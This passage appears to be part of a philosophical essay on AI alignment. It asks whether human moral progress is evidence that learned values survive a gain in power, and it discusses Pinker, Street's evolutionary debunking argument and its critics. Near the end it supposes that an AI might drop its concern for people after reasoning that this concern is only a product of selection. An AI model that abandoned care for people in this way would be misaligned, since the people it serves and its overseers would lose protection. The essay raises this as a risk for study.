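Incentives can also turn into values. Pinker draws on the sociologist Norbert Elias, who thought that as kings brought feuding nobles under control, self-restraint became first useful and then habitual. The Moriori law against killing similarly outlasted the conditions that probably produced it. If Elias was right, homicide fell partly because people themselves changed, though each new generation may still need courts and police to produce that change.

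Better evidence of changed values comes from cases where the victims could not retaliate. A state that stops torturing prisoners, for example, gains little safety by doing so. The clearest case is probably Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimate that the campaign cost Britain nearly 2 percent of its national income each year for sixty years, and that Britain lost about 5,000 lives. Britain had the strongest navy, and the enslaved Africans could not have forced it to act or repaid it for doing so.

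Power within Britain was divided. Kaufmann and Pape attribute much of the persistence of Britain's campaign against the slave trade to religious reformers whose support governments needed to stay in office. Before Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, hundreds of thousands of people had signed petitions, and enslaved people had rebelled in the Caribbean. Parliament granted 20 million pounds in compensation to the slave owners and nothing to the people they had enslaved. Concern for the enslaved was real and growing, but it changed the law because people who felt it could put political pressure on those who didn't.

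### From many people to one ruler

Nearly all of this history happened in societies where many people held some power. Reformers could publish, vote, strike or rebel, and each generation could correct some of the mistakes of the last. An agent with unchecked power would lose that source of correction, so its values might stay as they were when it took control.

The twentieth century's worst killings also show how little the average person's values may count. Pinker suggests that, by terrible luck, three exceptionally bloodthirsty men, Hitler, Stalin and Mao, took over powerful states and caused most of the century's deaths from war and genocide. This helps him explain why the century doesn't refute a general decline in violence, but it is also close to the pessimists' case, because a few people with too much power outweighed the improving habits of everyone else. The political scientist Rudolph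 Rummel estimated that from 1900 to 1987 totalitarian governments killed about 138 million people outside battle, authoritarian governments 28 million and democracies 2 million. Other scholars think some of his numbers are too high, but the ranking doesn't depend on exact figures.

Better values in the population would still help somewhat. In the earlier example, potential abusers were nine times as likely as others to win absolute power. If moral progress cut their share of the population from one in ten to one in twenty, their share of rulers would fall from half to about a third (5 × 9 = 45, compared with 95 × 1 = 95 for everyone else).

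A ruler can adopt the ideas of a more humane age unevenly, as Frederick the Great of Prussia did. He admired Voltaire and wrote a book against Machiavelli, and within days of taking the throne in 1740 he banned torture in most criminal cases. That December he invaded the Austrian province of Silesia, which set off years of war. He later admitted that he had partly wanted to make a name for himself. The new ideas had improved his treatment of prisoners but did not keep him from attacking a neighbor, and because he was an absolute monarch, nobody in Prussia could overrule him.

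A more encouraging case is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It didn't use them to conquer anyone, though some people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war before it built its own. But the United States had only about a dozen bombs in 1947, the Soviet army was enormous, and the president answered to Congress and the voters. It's also hard to say how much of its restraint came from decency and how much from weariness after a long war.

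### When the worst case grows

Average violence can fall even as wars become capable of killing more people. Pinker himself accepts that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive, and says this makes it meaningless to ask whether the world is safer overall. Cirillo and Taleb note that a Roman war could not have reached Australia, while a modern war could in principle kill everyone.

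Suppose that one period has a 1 percent chance each year of a war that kills 1 percent of humanity, and a later period has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a war that kills everybody.

| | Yearly chance | Share killed | Expected deaths per 100,000 a year | Chance of 80 years without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 1% | 1% | 10 | 45% |
| Later period | 0.1% | 100% | 100 | 92% |

War has become ten times rarer, but the expected number of deaths has become ten times larger. Someone who looks back over 80 years of the later period will very probably find no such war, and may conclude that people have become peaceful. Any period with survivors to study it will look safe in this respect, because nobody would survive the war that would show otherwise.

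The same reasoning applies to giving one agent unlimited power. A long record of good behavior by people who could each do limited harm can't rule out a small chance of disaster from an agent that could do unlimited harm, and no one else's successes would offset that agent's mistakes.

Pinker thinks the chance of nuclear war is very small. He notes that during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the American and Soviet leaders tried hard to find a way out and grew more afraid with each escalation. This is good evidence that people can hold enormous destructive power and pull back from using it. But Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid partly because each faced an enemy who could destroy his country in return.

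## Whether human standards can judge human values

Almost everyone now thinks the two leaders in the Cuban missile crisis were right to retreat, and almost everyone thinks the world is better without slave auctions. But the people who make these judgments got their values from the same history they are judging. A different history might have given them different values and left them just as satisfied with the result. Anyone who says that human values generalized well is using those values to decide what counts as "well". This circularity objection also applies to unfavorable verdicts, since people who condemn factory farming learned their values from human history too.

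### A bullet with no target

In the forum discussion *What is the most significant way you have changed your mind*, an optimist argued that human values came from inner misalignment, a mismatch between training and outcome, and called it "the only process in the known universe to ever generate human values". On this view, researchers should stop trying to prevent every mismatch and learn to cause one that leads to values compatible with ours.

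A critic replied that the process had not been aiming at human values. If a gun can fire one bullet, you expect it can fire another, but you don't expect the second to hit the first. Whatever values the process had produced, the people who held them could have admired it for producing them. The critic added that people tend to call whatever works "good" because thinking so helps them. If uniformity ever works better than variety, future people will learn to prefer uniformity.

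The optimist's own theory, which the other participants credit to Pope, makes this problem worse. It explains why people want the future to keep much of the present. When a person meets dogs, her brain forms circuits that process information about them, and these influence her choices in ways that keep the circuits in use. She would therefore object to a future without dogs, even if something more efficient replaced them. But the same would be true of anyone with such a brain, including a Roman who grew up watching gladiators and would object to a future without them.

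A defender of the theory agreed that evolution would usually produce values unlike human ones, but thought the better comparison was with the reward circuitry that shapes one person's values. The defender expects that you would mostly get along with a version of you who had grown up with the inborn rewards for small fluffy animals and scuttling spiders swapped. The two of you could agree to keep bunnies in one part of the galaxy and spiders in another. This is a better argument because it makes a prediction about many possible outcomes instead of praising the one that occurred. But the other version of you would still have all your remaining rewards, including whatever makes you care about people. The critic expected that a similar process in another kind of creature would make those creatures care about *each other*, and that people could at best hope to be their pets.

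### When approval is evidence

Suppose there are two possibilities. Either human values generalize well, or they drift at random and people approve of wherever they end up. To find out how much a piece of evidence should change our minds, we multiply the odds we started with by the *likelihood ratio*:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | values generalize well) ÷ P(evidence | values drift)

If people would approve of themselves with probability 0.95 whether their values generalized well or drifted, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, and their approval is no evidence. Asking more people doesn't help, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. A test that well-generalized values pass with probability 0.7 and drifting values pass with probability 0.2 is much more useful. The last column of the table shows how confident someone should be that values generalize well if they started at 50 percent.

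| Evidence | If values generalize well | If values drift | Ratio | New confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People approve of themselves | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 | 50% |
| Values pass the test | 0.7 | 0.2 | 3.5 | 78% |
| Values fail the test | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 27% |

These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that we need a test that drifting values would often fail. The test also has to measure something we care about. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* judges humanity by evolution's standard, which avoids using human values to judge themselves, but hardly anyone thinks that leaving more descendants makes people good.

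### Whether earlier people would approve

To avoid judging our values by our own standards, we can ask what our ancestors would think of them. The Puritans who settled Boston in 1630 wanted to practice their religion freely, but most of their leaders thought it sinful to tolerate false religions. Between 1659 and 1661, their colony hanged four Quakers who had returned after being banished. The founders would probably be pleased that nearly every child in Boston now learns to read, since the colony passed a law in 1647 requiring larger towns to provide teachers. But they would be appalled that Quakers, Catholics and atheists live there undisturbed.

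This test is only partly circular, because the judges don't share all our values. But they are dead, so we have to guess their verdict. We could imagine telling them everything people have learned since and giving them time to reconsider. Many of them might then accept religious tolerance, but our own values would influence what we chose to tell them and when we decided they had thought about it properly.

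Failure is also hard to interpret. Most people today think Boston's founders were wrong about Quakers and that the city's values have improved. If they are right, a society can fail the test *because* its values got better, and a society that was always cruel can pass it.

### Whether early values predict conduct in power

In May 1791, Maximilien Robespierre asked France's National Assembly to abolish the death penalty, and the Assembly refused. Two years later he joined the committee that effectively governed France. During the Terror of 1793 and 1794, French courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. In June 1794 he backed a law that denied lawyers to defendants in political trials and allowed the court only acquittal or death.

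Comparing what Robespierre did in power with his earlier speech against the death penalty almost completely avoids using human values to judge human values, because the standard comes from his own words. Admirers and opponents of the guillotine could agree that the speech was a poor guide to what he later did. The test still requires some judgment, because people can disagree about whether a value changed or always had exceptions. For example, when Robespierre demanded the king's execution in December 1792, he said he still opposed the death penalty in general.

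But the test measures only whether a ruler's values lasted, not whether they were good. Hitler described his hatred of Jews in *Mein Kampf* years before he took power, and then acted on it. One case also can't show how often early values last. Someone else could have picked Nelson Mandela, who told a court in 1964 that he opposed domination by white people and by black people, and who kept to this as president thirty years later. A fair test would require choosing rulers by their early statements alone, before looking at what they did.

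Of these tests, this one is the closest to the claim about empowerment, because it measures whether learned values survive a gain in power. Nobody has run it on a large, unbiased sample, and even then, every ruler in the sample would be someone others could check.

### How outsiders fared

From 1945 to 1952, the United States and its allies occupied Japan, which had surrendered and could no longer defend itself. Men's life expectancy there rose from about 50 years in 1947 to nearly 60 in the early 1950s. Peace and new medicines would have raised it under almost any government, and American leaders soon wanted Japan as an ally against the Soviet Union. Still, the increase is some evidence that the occupiers did not treat the country as badly as they could have.

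People with very different values would count the same number of deaths. They would still have to agree that survival matters, but the Japanese, whose lives were at stake, surely thought it did. The circularity objection is therefore weak when applied to the minimal standard of safety, since victims can say for themselves that they don't want to die or be slaves.

Life expectancy is much less informative about the demanding standard, and the test is harder to apply to outsiders who can't speak. To say that chickens have done badly under human rule, people have to decide what a good life for a chicken is, and they will use human values to do it.

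### Whether separate cultures agree

Around 500 BC, Confucius told his students not to do to others what they would not want done to themselves. Rabbi Hillel gave almost the same rule in Jerusalem more than four centuries later, very probably without having heard of Confucius. If moral ideas drifted at random, two distant cultures would be unlikely to arrive at the same one.

This counts against random drift, but shared instincts could also explain the agreement. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) lists judgments that people make in very different cultures, such as that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should repay those who treat us well. She thinks these judgments are common largely because people who felt this way left more descendants. If shared instincts give cultures a 0.7 probability of agreeing whether or not they are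 right, the ratio is 0.7 ÷ 0.7, which is 1 again.

Comparing minds with separate origins would be better. Chimpanzees also seem to repay favors, but they are our close relatives. The critic who used the bullet analogy suggested simulating evolution twice and checking how much the creatures from one run approved of the other run's world. They couldn't yet see how to make this work, and were unsure whether the obstacles came from the simplicity of the simulations or from the question itself.

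### Street's dilemma

Street is mainly concerned with *moral realists*, who believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or feels about them, though her argument covers all values, including prudential ones. She imagines people who had evolved to be more like lions. Men would often feel that they had to kill children who weren't theirs, and the children's mothers wouldn't hold it against them. These people could also think carefully about morality, but they would presumably reach very different conclusions from ours.

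A realist has to explain how natural selection's influence on our values relates to the moral truth. Street considers two answers and rejects both.

- **There is no relation.** Selection then pushed our values about as wind and tides push a boat that someone wants to sail to Bermuda. The boat could reach Bermuda, but only by extraordinary luck, so most of our values are probably mistaken.
- **Selection favored people who could perceive moral truths.** Street thinks a simpler explanation is better. People who believed they should look after their children did look after them, and so had more descendants, whether or not the belief was true. This kind of explanation also covers the common tendency to treat outsiders worse, which many people now consider a mistake.

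Street argues that we can't rely on reflection to correct our values if selection distorted all of them, because we can only test a value against our other values, together with the facts, and those other values would be distorted too. This extends the circularity charge from people's present opinions to everything they could come to think by reasoning from them.

This kind of argument can take away your reason for holding a belief without showing that the belief is false. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) gives an example. Suppose you learn that somebody gave you a pill that makes people believe baobab trees are native to Australia. You no longer have a reason to believe it, though it could still be true, and one species of baobab is in fact native there. Similarly, Street's argument shows that a realist would need some further reason to think cruelty is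 wrong, not that cruelty is fine.

In *Darwin and moral realism*, Skarsaune (2011) argues that realists can answer Street whether a particular claim about value is true or false, so her dilemma adds nothing to the doubts they already had. Even if he is right, anyone who wants to judge human history needs to know whether that claim is true.

### A judgment that selection might not explain

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, accept much of Street's argument but think one principle escapes it, which is that we should do what is best for the well-being of all. Selection should have worked against this principle, because people who treated strangers' children like their own would have left fewer descendants. They conclude that people reached it by reason. The ability to reason helped our ancestors survive, and it may have come as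 a package that also let people do advanced mathematics and recognize moral truths.

If they are right, people have at least one standard they didn't simply inherit and can use it to judge their other values. People could then condemn favoritism toward their own families or species without worrying that the condemnation was just another product of selection.

Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that a belief isn't true just because selection didn't directly cause it. If belief in a moral principle is a by-product of an ability that evolved for other purposes, that explains why people hold it, and the principle's truth adds nothing to the explanation. Mathematics may be a better model for ethics than he allows, since people trust some mathematical results that never helped anyone survive. But moral philosophers have no method that settles disputes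 as well as checking proofs does in mathematics.

Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, raises an objection that is harder to answer. The principle requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what anyone's good consists of. To use it, we need beliefs such as that suffering is bad. Selection explains that belief about as easily as any, because an animal that enjoyed injuring itself would have been unlikely to survive for long. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit favoritism toward our families, it also discredits the belief that suffering is bad, and we can't use the principle to decide what to do. Kahane also notes that people's opinions about which moral views evolution can explain tend to match the views they already held.

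De Lazari-Radek and Singer also cite support from leading thinkers in several traditions, including Judaism, Confucianism and Buddhism. Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, replies that kindness in these traditions mostly depends on social roles or on returning what others have done, which is very different from complete impartiality. An egoist could also cite these traditions, since many of them approve of some self-love. The agreement between Confucius and Hillel on a rule for dealing with other people doesn't show that either would have wanted a father to treat his son like a stranger.

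### Two readings of the same history

Moral realists and anti-realists can agree on the history of abolition and still disagree about whether abolitionists discovered a moral truth. Realists think they did, because slavery was wrong even when nearly everyone accepted it. On this view, later generations may know more about morality than earlier ones, as they know more about medicine. But a whole civilization could also move away from the moral truth while approving of each change, and surveying its members would not reveal the mistake.

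Street is an anti-realist. In the kind of view she uses as an example, a person's reasons for acting depend on which of their judgments would survive scrutiny in light of all their others. People can still be wrong on this view. A slaveholder who valued liberty and hated cruelty may have been wrong about slavery by his own standards, and the abolitionists could have shown him this. But if a slaveholder's values still supported slavery after he had fully thought them through, no standard independent of everyone's attitudes would make him mistaken. People who rejected slavery could still oppose him and free his slaves.

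Realists and anti-realists also mean different things when they ask whether values generalized well. An anti-realist like Street would naturally ask whether earlier people would endorse the change after reflection, so the verdict of Boston's founders, if we could get it, would nearly answer the question. A realist would treat their verdict as the opinion of some fallible people. The same verdict could therefore have a high likelihood ratio for the anti-realist and a ratio near 1 for the realist.

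Moral realists and anti-realists may also expect different things from AI. A realist can hope that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth, though it might not act on what it discovered. An anti-realist has no reason to expect that an AI with alien values would correct them by thinking harder.

### Judging by continuity

Optimists have a good answer to the circularity charge. They can say that alignment researchers want AI systems to keep the values people have, and that researchers can check this by comparing the systems' values with people's, without having to discover the moral truth. For example, we can ask whether the dog lover still cares about dogs after she becomes powerful without proving that caring about dogs is good. Hauskeller's discussion of self-interest supports this approach. He thinks evolution gives us reason to doubt that our concern for ourselves reflects an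 objective truth, but no reason to stop acting on it.

This seems right, and it makes some of the human evidence usable. If people usually kept their values after gaining a lot of power, that would be encouraging whatever those values were. But the bullet analogy then raises a different problem. The first bullet couldn't miss, because nobody had chosen a target. Now people want the second bullet to land very close to the first, and they can't judge their aim by how much they like where the first one landed.

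Continuity may also be hard to maintain. Dale and Saad point out that an AI could change its values in response to evolutionary arguments like Street's, whether or not the arguments are sound. An AI that began by caring about people might drop this concern after deciding, through reasoning no worse than that of many philosophers, that it was only a product of selection.

Continuity also doesn't settle whether the original values are worth copying. Dale and Saad doubt that human preferences are the right target, since some people are sadists, and they think humanity's moral record suggests that an AI aligned with human preferences might cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one. If the founders of Massachusetts had built a powerful AI in 1659 and aligned it perfectly with their own values, it would have continued to hang Quakers. An optimist could reply that the founders should have given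 the AI their ability to reconsider as well as their opinions, since their descendants became tolerant partly by reconsidering. But someone would still have had to judge which changes of mind were improvements, and the only people available to do so in 1659 were those carrying out the hangings and those who disagreed with them.
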